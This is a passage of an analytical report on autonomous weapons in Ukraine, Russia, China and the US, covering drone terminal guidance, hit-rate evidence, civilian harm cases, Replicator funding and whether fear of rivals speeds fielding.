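The Navy has revived the anti-ship Tomahawk. *US Navy To Field ‘Game-Changer’ Anti-Ship Tomahawk By September* (Capaccio, 2025) reports that the Navy planned to start putting a new version on destroyers by late September 2025, and that its readiness chief saw the missile as a "game-changer" against the larger Chinese fleet. Army Recognition reports that a destroyer fired one during Operation Epic Fury in 2026. The new missile has a seeker and a two-way data link. McGrath had chosen a data link over more autonomy when Scharre asked which feature he would most want in a future missile. Rivalry with China may have helped to revive the weapon, but the new version has more human control than the 1982 one.

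The Army also wants a loitering missile again, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Wants Loitering Capability For LRPM*. In May 2026 Shield AI (2026), an American defence company, announced that the Pentagon had chosen its autonomy software for LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone meant to overwhelm defences in large numbers. A person may still choose the targets even if software coordinates the swarm.

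Cheap drones remove one of McGrath's reasons for holding fire. A captain with a few million-dollar missiles would not risk one where there might be no target, but a commander with hundreds of cheap drones can lose many of them. Scharre adds that a reusable drone can fly home if it finds nothing. Neither low price nor reusability makes the software better at telling a merchant ship from a warship, and a commander who can search more of the sea will send drones past more merchant ships.

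## How reliable is terminal guidance in Ukrainian and Russian drones, and why was it fielded?

Terminal guidance helps small drones hit targets that jamming would otherwise protect, but nobody seems to have published a careful measurement of how much it helps. Ukraine and Russia fielded it mainly because jamming was already bringing down their drones, so the simplest version is poor evidence that military competition lowers safety standards. Newer versions are more relevant to that question because their software finds targets itself, sometimes far behind the front. Both armies began using such software in 2025 and 2026.

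### How jamming cuts the link

An FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer drowns them out by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian forces use large generator-powered jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around something valuable. *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a late 2024 Reuters report carried by the Christian Science Monitor, describes how jammers spread from the most valuable equipment to trenches and ordinary vehicles.

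A small jammer near a drone can drown out a distant pilot's commands because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 metres from it, the jamming signal reaches the drone 1,600 times stronger than the commands. The drone may therefore fly normally for most of its journey and lose contact in the last few seconds.

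As a drone descends, hills, trees and buildings can also block its link to the pilot, even without jamming. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, describes this problem in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). He recalls that pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there after they lost control. This might work against a truck, but it works poorly against a target as small as a doorway.

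Some of the interference came from Jajcay's own side. About 3 percent of his team's sorties failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least 3 percent more failed because another drone was using the same frequency. Ukrainian infantry with portable jammers often switched them on when they heard a drone, before they knew whose it was.

### How the software finishes the attack

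Terminal guidance replaces the pilot for the part of the flight where the link is weakest. Most versions work roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and marks it.
2. The software saves the small patch of the image that contains the target.
3. In each new frame, it searches near the last position for the best match and updates the saved patch as the target grows or turns.
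4. It measures how far the target has drifted from the drone's course, steers to correct the error and repeats the last two steps until impact.

The VGI-9, which CSIS describes as one of the most widely used systems, also has a cruise control that the pilot can use before marking a target. If the screen shows heavy interference, the pilot can switch it on to hold the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming. After the pilot locks on to a target, the software can finish the attack alone, though the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives.

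The lock has to last through a lot of frames. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 25 seconds to cover 500 metres, which is 750 frames if the camera records 30 a second. If the software had a one in a thousand chance of losing the target in each frame, it would keep the lock all the way only 47 percent of the time. At one in ten thousand, it would succeed 93 percent of the time. From two kilometres away, the same error rates would give 5 and 74 percent. (Real errors come in clusters, so these figures only show why a long approach is so much harder than a short one.)

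The target also appears smaller in the image at longer range. A cheap camera might produce a picture 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view. A six-metre vehicle would be about nineteen pixels wide at 100 metres and about four at 500 metres. This probably explains the Ukrainian manufacturer's complaint about FPV cameras at that distance. Better cameras help, but they are expensive for a drone that will fly only once.

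The software can fail in several ways:

| Problem | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Shadow, smoke or tree cover | The saved patch no longer matches anything and the drone loses its lock |
| Clutter | The lock slides onto a nearby object with similar contrast |
| Decoys | The drone accurately hits an inflatable tank |
| Lookalikes | The software treats a civilian van as a military one |
| Snow, fog or unusual paint | The software fails to recognise a real target |
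| Obstacles | The drone tracks the target correctly but flies into a building on the way |

Simple trackers and recognition software tend to fail differently. A tracker follows a patch of contrast without identifying what it shows, so it can drift from an armoured vehicle to a pile of debris, as the Russian Lancet in the 2024 footage may have done. Recognition software compares objects with categories it has learned, so an enemy can try to cause errors by changing how the objects look. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports that Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to do this. Russia also repainted aircraft and put tyres on them after a Ukrainian drone attack on its airfields.

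Recognition software still misses much that people notice. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, despite plenty of training footage of Russian tanks.

Some products combine tracking and recognition, which makes it harder to say whether the pilot or the software chose the target. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. He said that if he marked a point two or three kilometres from a car, the software would adjust the aim onto the car by itself. This is useful when the car is alone on a road, but if two cars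 are close together, the software may select which one to hit.

### The cable that keeps the pilot in control

A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands through a cable, so the pilot sees a clear picture until impact and can still turn away from the wrong target. The drone needs no radio frequency and can save enough battery to land beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle.

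But the cable adds weight, so the drone can carry less explosive. The cable also snags on obstacles, and the drone cannot easily circle a target or double back without tangling it. Several operators told Jajcay they resisted using these drones. At the time, a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, and Ukraine was chronically short of them.

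Both armies used fibre-optic drones widely despite these drawbacks. StrategyPage's *Winning* puts them at 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones, but without a clear source, so these figures are rough at best. The cable gave both armies a way to beat jamming on short flights while keeping a person in control, but it is much less practical for a drone that has to fly 100 kilometres.

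### What the hit rates measure

Claims that guidance raises the hit rate to 80 percent are common, but the figures come from small or vaguely described samples:

| Source of the figure | Date | Sample | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, to Reuters | July 2024 | Most FPV units | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, a prediction |
| CSIS interviews | By mid-2025 | Operators and manufacturers | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% |
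| Jajcay | 2024–25 | One team over six months | 43%, or 20–30% counting refused missions | No figure |
| The Fourth Law, a manufacturer | 2025 | One brigade | 20% | 80%, preliminary |

Reported hit rates without guidance differ. The official thought 30 to 50 percent was normal for most units, while the operators who spoke to CSIS thought only a highly skilled pilot could achieve that. They may have been counting different things. Jajcay's team hit its target on 43 percent of its sorties, excluding missions it refused because of weather, technical faults or interference. With those included, the rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent.

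Jajcay also counted a hit only if the warhead exploded. On about 10 percent of sorties, the drone reached the target but the warhead did not explode. In total, 53 percent of the drones reached their targets, and nearly a fifth of those were duds. At that dud rate, his team's hit rate could not have exceeded about 81 percent even if every drone had reached its target, so reaching 80 percent by his measure would have required almost flawless software.

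The Fourth Law's figure could still be right if its drones had more reliable warheads, or if the brigade counted every drone that reached its target. But the figure is preliminary and comes from the manufacturer, and DroneXL doesn't give the number of sorties. If the brigade had flown only 20 guided sorties, for example, 16 hits would be consistent with a true rate from about 56 to 94 percent. The brigade might also have used its guided drones in better weather or against easier targets. The company also says its module makes a successful mission two to five times as likely.

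Strikes are also hard to confirm because the pilot often loses the video when the software takes over. An executive at NORDA Dynamics, which had delivered more than 10,000 units of its targeting software by late 2024, said that jamming often prevented anyone from confirming a strike. He was sure of three destroyed tanks and described many hits on supply targets. The real number was presumably much higher, but the sorties where guidance matters most are also the hardest to check. A second drone can watch from above, but only if its own link survives.

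CSIS adds that soldiers using guided drones expect them to land within a "reasonable radius", not on a chosen part of a vehicle. A strike may therefore count as a hit even if the tank can still drive away. Guidance very probably makes drones more reliable under jamming, since even a mediocre tracker is better than a lost control link, but the evidence is too weak to establish whether it doubles the hit rate or quadruples it.

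### What each hit costs

A module does not need to be very good to save money. The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. These examples use Jajcay's estimate of $500 a sortie and the Fourth Law's price of about $70 for a module:

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV | $500 | 20% | $2,500 |
| With a module | $570 | 22.8% | $2,500 |
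| With a module | $570 | 40% | $1,425 |
| With a module | $570 | 80% | $713 |
| Fibre-optic | $1,000 | 40% | $2,500 |

The module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate from 20 percent to more than 22.8 percent. A fibre-optic drone costs twice as much as an ordinary one, so it has to double the hit rate to pay for itself. For a team that already hits on 43 percent of sorties, the module has to raise the rate to 49 percent, which is still a fairly small increase.

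Guidance also saves pilots' time, which matters to an army short of soldiers. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike under good conditions. That works out to 75 minutes per hit at a 20 percent hit rate and about 19 minutes at 80 percent. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day, whereas the standard Ukrainian course for FPV pilots took about five weeks.

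These calculations don't count attacks on the wrong target. For example, two modules could each hit their targets with 80 of every 100 drones. The first module's 20 misses might all fall in empty fields, while 18 of the second's fall in fields and two hit civilian vans. Both modules would cost $713 per hit, so a buyer who looked only at that number would have no reason to prefer the first.

An army could correct this by putting a price on each wrong attack. If it set the price at $71,500, the second module would be no better than an ordinary drone with a 20 percent hit rate and no wrong attacks. At any higher price, the army would do better to leave the module off. But the army doesn't pay that price. The people in the vans bear the harm, and the modified race model predicts the least safety in that situation.

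The calculation also compares drones only with other drones. A mortar shell cost less than $100, and most of Jajcay's missions were second strikes on targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. His commanders sometimes insisted on flying drones into areas where Russian jammers were almost certainly active. It seems that armies will use an unreliable weapon simply because they have it and somebody else paid for it, which has little to do with a rival's progress.

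### Russia's Lancet, Tyuvik and Molniya

Russia's more ambitious guidance systems have a mixed record. The Lancet's automatic lock malfunctioned in late 2023 and early 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War, and Western experts doubted that it could reliably recognise objects. Russia kept using it anyway, though its developers were also turning to fibre-optic drones.

Later Lancets reportedly have better sensors and retrained software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites an operator who said a program called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. The manufacturer says the Lancet has hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike thought a person was probably steering the Lancet.

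Operators of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, choose the target, as they do with a guided FPV, and the drone homes in on it without satellite navigation or a radio link. Its developers first showed and tested it in June 2024 and announced mass production in May 2025. They have described what it can do, but there is little independent evidence of how often it works.

Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but CSIS found no confirmed use of them in the war. CSIS takes this as a strong sign that the technology never got past the concept stage, because Russia has been willing to use experimental and unfinished systems in combat. If so, Russia holds back some autonomous systems, but mainly those that barely work.

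The cheap Molniya has been far more successful. Volunteers built the first ones in garages out of foam and plywood, for a reported $300 each, and the government later paid for mass production. Every mass-produced version has basic homing software, which follows a moving object that stands out from its background without identifying it. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, which cost around $50,000 each. If Russia had mainly wanted the most capable software, it would have favored the Lancet.

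### The V2U and the missing modem

The V2U goes further than these drones because its software reportedly selects the target. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukrainian intelligence first spotted it at an event in Kazan in September 2024. By May 2025, Russian forces were flying it in three areas of the front, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

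V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried a modem for mobile phone networks, so an operator may have been able to contact them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other way to communicate. Removing the link made the drone more reliable in one sense, because it was more likely to complete its mission with no link to jam. But it also removed a safeguard against unintended engagement, because nobody could call the drone back if it went after the wrong target.

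According to CSIS, Russia kept developing and using the V2U despite civilian casualties. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked. It is hard to tell whether this was a malfunction, since nobody outside Russia seems to know what the drones were programmed to look for.

By late 2026, Russia had several systems of this kind. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator.

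### Ukraine's drones fly further

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted for that year. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that guidance spread to FPVs on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range "middle strike" drones in 2026. He argues that this largely solved the jamming problem that had frustrated Jajcay. Guidance clearly became much more common, but his claim about jamming would be easier to assess with new hit rates as detailed as Jajcay's.

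The best-known middle strike drone is the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told the military publication Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). This shows that Ukraine trusts the drone enough to use it in large numbers, but it doesn't show how often the drone hits its target or what else it hits.

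Ukrainian officials have usually said that people make the decision to attack, a position Reuters reported in November 2025. DroneXL wrote the same year that Ukraine would not let its deep-strike drones choose their own targets because the drones spent too long over Russian cities and other civilian areas. This is one of the clearest examples of restraint in the war, since Ukraine was giving up a possible advantage while fighting for survival.

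A more recent statement by Ukraine's defence ministry, reported by Euromaidan Press, describes a less obvious human role in attacks by the Hornet, a middle strike drone. An operator flies the drone to a designated area, where the onboard software takes over, looks for military equipment, marks what it recognises and dives. The statement does not mention anyone approving the marked target. This need not contradict the earlier policy, because deep strikes go much further into Russia, and an operator might still be watching. But if the software chooses among several vehicles by itself, the Hornet probably counts as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

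Ukraine may have crossed that line earlier in a test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that about two years earlier a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. This single test is not evidence that Ukraine had put such drones into regular service.

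Longer flights raise the risk to civilians. Relatively few remain near the front line, though some do. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a medical facility near Pokrovsk attributed 70 percent of the injuries it saw among soldiers and civilians to FPV attacks along highways. Supply routes 100 kilometres behind the front carry far more civilian traffic, so a drone with the same recognition error rate would attack more civilian vehicles there, as in the earlier example of tanks in a town.

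Supply convoys are also harder for recognition software to identify than tanks, because a military van may look just like a civilian one. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said in 2025 that the software could tell a tank from a person, but that nobody had solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian. If 1 percent of 10,000 Hornets attacked the wrong vehicle over three months, there would be 100 such attacks. No public figure shows whether the true share is higher or lower.

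With so many drones in use, even a small error rate produces many errors. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September 2026 that drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes.

### Attacks on the wrong target

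The best-documented case is from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), The Insider's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software picked a target in the last part of the flight. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. Kramer (2026), who reported the story for the Times, writes that the drone hit a wall on its way to the station.

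Ukrainian experts had found cheap Nvidia computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones that had no antennas for remote control. Unencrypted data on the computer they examined included terrain images and code listing the objects the drone was supposed to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. This is unusually good evidence, although most of the technical analysis came from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians.

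*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) oversimplifies somewhat in calling the drone "fully autonomous", because people had chosen the petrol station as its target. The software seems to have been targeting the right kind of object, but the drone failed to steer to it and hit the building. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, which might have killed even more people. The attack is evidence that the drone was unreliable, but the operators' decision to aim it at a petrol station probably put civilians in more danger than the software fault did.

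Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from an autonomous Russian drone. Earlier reports of harm from the V2U include OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), which mentions attacks on groups of people at markets. But AI wrote that summary, and it is much weaker evidence than the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia.

Russia has made similar accusations against Ukraine. In *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Feshchuk, 2026), a Russian state media report, the head of a Russian drone company says the Hornet's software could cause it to attack a civilian bus. He names no incident and has an obvious motive to make the claim, but the danger is real, since the Hornet apparently uses recognition software on roads where buses run.

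The lack of confirmed Ukrainian cases is only weak evidence that there have been none, because outside investigators cannot easily reach roads in Russia or occupied Ukraine. Both governments also have reason to keep quiet about their mistakes.

### Did either army field guidance too early?

Short-range terminal guidance does not meet all the conditions for premature fielding. Without it, a drone that lost its link would usually miss. Fibre-optic drones were often better, but many units could not get enough of them. The second condition is met because soldiers and manufacturers knew the software was immature, but they were using it to improve a weapon that already failed most of the time. A person usually chose the target, and relatively few civilians were nearby.

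The reason for fielding terminal guidance does not fit the race argument very well either. Simple guidance was a countermeasure to jamming, and Ukraine would have wanted it even if Russia had no guided drones of its own. Some Ukrainians do talk about a race, including Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, who predicted that Ukraine would have to win the contest for autonomous weapons by 2027.

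*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggests that wars may push states to deploy less safe AI, but only if making AI safer greatly reduces its performance and the need for speed outweighs the preference for reliable systems. Short-range guidance is a poor test of this idea because the software made the weapon more reliable. The V2U and the Hornet are better tests because more human control could shorten their range or leave them open to jamming.

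Some developers have been cautious for the reasons Horowitz would expect. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, said his firm was not pursuing full autonomy and pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years on self-driving cars without producing one people could be sure of. Euromaidan Press found that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, were wary of autonomous weapons that might attack their own side.

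The V2U probably meets the first two conditions if harm to civilians counts, since Russia kept using it after such harm and removed the only link that might have let an operator intervene. It is much less clear that fear of Ukraine lowered Russia's standard, because a military that sends a drone to a petrol station in a city may already have had a very low standard for civilian safety.

The Hornet is the case most likely to show whether competition weakened a real restriction. Ukraine had set limits on machine-chosen targets, the software still could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and the pressure to cut Russian supply lines was intense. Keeping a person in control also seems possible for at least some flights, since a Russian security source quoted by the state news agency TASS said that Ukraine still actively steered some of the drones it sent against its most valuable targets.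 Calling this premature fielding would require evidence that Ukraine dropped a requirement for human approval because it feared what Russia would otherwise gain, and its public statements so far do not make clear whether it has dropped the requirement.

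## Do exaggerated estimates of a rival's autonomy speed up fielding?

Since 2023 the United States has sped up its drone programmes mainly because China can build so many drones, not because American officials think those drones are especially autonomous. Exaggerated claims about autonomy are common, but it is much harder to find a weapon that a rival put into service early because of such a claim.

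### Why autonomy is easy to overestimate

Belief in a missile gap ended when satellites photographed the places where Soviet missiles might have been. But photographs cannot establish how autonomous a drone is, because a remotely flown drone can look exactly like one that picks its own targets, and a software update may turn the first into the second. An analyst who sees a thousand Chinese drones cannot tell whether all of them choose their own targets or none do. A worst-case estimate, which takes the most threatening reading of uncertain evidence, would assume that all of them do.

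AI development is also hard to monitor. Fujimoto and Benz note that advances in AI can come from small laboratories and computing clusters, whereas nuclear weapons need a lot of infrastructure.

In a war, wreckage helps a military judge how autonomous its rival's weapons are. Ukraine examined V2U drones it had brought down and learned that Russia had removed their modems. Its experts also read a list of targets off another drone's computer. The United States has no comparable supply of Chinese wreckage, so it has to rely much more on what China publishes.

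Governments and manufacturers often publish flattering accounts of their own systems. A government may hope to frighten its enemies, and a company may hope to win sales. The Russian firm Kronshtadt promoted drone swarms for years without any confirmed use in the war. People on the other side can also gain from taking such claims seriously, because a strong rival helps them argue for a bigger budget.

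### The robot tank that lost its signal

Russia's Uran-9 is a 12-ton robot vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. It impressed foreign militaries when Russia unveiled it, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. Then Russia tried it in Syria. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at the Russian defence ministry, described the results to a conference in St Petersburg, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* summarises them:

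- Operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings. The intended range was 1.8 miles (about 3 kilometres), according to Task & Purpose.
- They lost control 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- The cannon fired late six times and failed completely once.
- The vehicle could shoot only while standing still, and one of its optical sensors often reported objects that weren't there.

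Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots could not yet do their assigned tasks in conventional combat.

The lost signals also show how little autonomy the Uran-9 had, because losing contact for an hour and a half is a much bigger problem for a remotely driven vehicle than for one that can carry on alone. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes the Uran-9 as remotely operated, with limited autonomous functions if the signal fails and a limited ability to find and attack enemies by itself.

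Foreign overestimates of the Uran-9 seem to have affected only what people said about it. There is no clear sign that they led another army to raise its budget or field a robot vehicle sooner. They may not have lasted long enough to have that effect, because developing an armoured vehicle takes years and a Russian official, Anisimov, made the Uran-9's failures public. If he had kept quiet, foreign planners might have overestimated the vehicle for much longer.

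Within months of the conference, Russia's army was moving to adopt the vehicle, according to Task & Purpose. Unless engineers had fixed a great deal in that time, Russia was adopting a weapon it knew was inadequate. But nothing connects the decision to fear of a foreign robot, and national prestige would explain it just as well.

### What Chinese officers write for each other

The Chinese military calls the spread of AI and other advanced technology through warfare "intelligentization". It is the third stage of its modernisation, after mechanisation and the adoption of information technology. Much of the writing about it is confident. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, and a 2025 article in the Chinese military's newspaper described the future of air warfare as "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

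Writers in Chinese specialist journals are more pessimistic. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. These writers worried about cyber security, keeping communications open in a major war, and poor military data. They also thought China's standards and its test and evaluation were not rigorous enough. Many had misgivings about using AI they couldn't trust, because it might hit their own side, kill civilians, start or escalate a war, or fight badly.

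Horowitz would expect most of these reasons for caution. But Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show how common such doubts are among Chinese officers. Only 20 had authors from the Chinese military or its academies, and Bresnick doesn't claim that any of the authors influence policy. Still, open criticism of the Chinese military can damage a career, so the published doubts are probably sincere.

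Many of the authors also believed China was behind the United States. Bresnick told Lawfare on a podcast that Americans worry about China catching up, while people in China worry that the gap may be widening. If both are thinking of the same technologies, at least one side is overestimating the other.

More recent evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study of more than 9,000 public requests by the Chinese military for AI-related products in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapon. The study mostly leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles, so it provides little evidence about how close China is to fielding autonomous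 weapons.

Some of the requests do respond to American strength. Many sought technology for detecting US ships and submarines or for countering American satellites. The study in turn recommends that the United States respond to China's rapid prototyping by reforming how it buys weapons and experimenting faster. So even an accurate picture of small Chinese experiments can become an argument for American speed. (The study also asks for "responsible" adoption and for talks with China.)

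China also has domestic reasons to hurry. Probasco and colleagues write that the Chinese military sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for weak officers. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that Chinese leaders might turn to AI in command if corruption persists and they doubt their generals' loyalty. It also lists unreliable AI as a significant obstacle.

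The Chinese military's newspaper continues to promise that human commanders will have final authority, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the military can keep this promise. If China did put unreliable AI into its command system, the cause could be distrust of its own officers rather than an exaggerated estimate of American autonomy.

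### Replicator: thousands promised, hundreds delivered

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It was meant to overcome China's advantage in mass, which Hicks described as "more ships, more missiles, more forces", according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

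The fear behind Replicator was about how much China could manufacture. Horowitz, who worked on the program at the Pentagon, said the problem was the magnitude of everything China was building at once (Robertson, 2025, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*). China's DJI alone had about 90 percent of the consumer drone market. Outsiders can check production much more easily than software, and the estimate of China's production seems to have been broadly right.

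Two other motives had little to do with any estimate of China. Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do, and Hicks wanted to prove that the Pentagon could buy things quickly. Contracts often took more than ten years to get equipment to soldiers.

Only hundreds of systems had arrived by the deadline. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme until shortly before, was more positive at an August 2025 event transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). He said thousands more were on contract, and an army brigade that had owned no modern drones now had several types. The brigade's commander said they were among his most lethal weapons, but his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

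Replicator probably got some drones to soldiers sooner, but this isn't strong evidence of premature fielding. One of its main purchases was the Switchblade 600, which Ukraine was already using and whose earlier versions had a human pilot. General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, argued for giving troops a "60% solution" and letting them find out what works. That is reasonable for a scouting drone, since its users will soon notice if it fails, but it would be much riskier for software that chooses targets, because users may never learn about its mistakes.

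Ukraine's drone boats, which had inspired the Americans, were mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000. The US Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. In a July 2025 test off California, described by Reuters, one boat stalled and another hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

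These were tests, so they show that the technology was immature but not that the Navy had fielded it. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with a software supplier, which is some evidence of restraint. But the boat maker was already producing dozens a month. As with the Atlas missile, the Navy was buying the hardware while tests were still revealing serious faults, though it could at least keep the boats and replace the software.

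The shortfall didn't lead the Pentagon to scale back. It moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) within Special Operations Command, as The Washington Times reported in November 2025. The Congressional Research Service and DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) give the money for Replicator and then the DAWG:

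| Fiscal year | Funding |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $300 million, which the Pentagon asked to move from other programmes |
| 2024 | $200 million from Congress |
| 2025 | $500 million (request) |
| 2026 | $225.9 million for the DAWG |
| 2027 | Up to $54.6 billion for the DAWG (request) |

The last request is about 240 times the previous year's funding. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion more (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In July the DAWG became a deputy office under a new manager for all uncrewed systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth also wants a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027.

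Officials have partly justified this growth by pointing to rivals. Owen West, an adviser on the Pentagon's drone programme, told senators in March 2026 that adversaries were making drones by the millions, and cited Hegseth's view that "our major risk here is risk aversion". The hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), also records that soldiers would score competing drones on ease of use and lethality, neither of which measures how often a drone with target recognition attacks the wrong vehicle.

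Only about 8 percent of the money is specifically for autonomy. Oliverio's breakdown of a $53.6 billion request for 2027 shows $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", compared with $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for logistics. The Pentagon has also struggled to get drones in large numbers. By 25 August 2026, manufacturers had delivered only 13,440 of the 22,320 small attack drones it ordered after a competition that spring. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) attributes the shortfall to a lack of parts. Fear of China's output has clearly changed the rhetoric and very probably the budget, but it has affected fielding dates much less, because more money doesn't immediately increase the supply of motors and batteries.

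Replicator may also have misled China. The Pentagon announced plans for thousands of autonomous systems, delivered hundreds and kept the number delivered secret, so a cautious Chinese planner would have had to prepare for thousands.

### Would better information help?

Correcting such mistakes could sometimes reduce safety. In the race models, a leader can put more effort into safety if it learns that its lead is larger than it thought, but has more reason to cut corners if it learns that its lead is smaller.

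Better information should calm American officials who overestimate Chinese autonomy, because they would learn that their lead is larger than they thought. Bresnick, in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues for "right-sizing" the threat because China still depends on foreign chips and may lack skilled staff. Chinese planners might react differently if they learned how few Replicator drones had arrived, because they would find themselves closer to the United States than they had thought. Stafford and colleagues expect a laggard to take risks when it has a realistic chance of catching up.

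This danger is probably small for drones. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information makes a race riskier than private information only when a slight lead is likely to decide the race, and having slightly better drones rarely decides a war.

### Proposals to reduce misjudgement

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time is right for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They cite a 2020 proposal by Horowitz and colleagues for leading AI states to be more open about their military research. They also describe a proposal for states to agree on levels of autonomy, so that governments mean the same thing when they call a weapon autonomous.

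Militaries could also share their test practices. For example, each could tell the other how many civilian vehicles a target recogniser must correctly ignore before entering service. An army that believed its rival was following such a rule would worry less about being the only one to wait. But the rival could lie, and nobody has a way to check. Detailed results would also help an enemy work out how to fool the software, so a military might share its procedures but keep the results secret.

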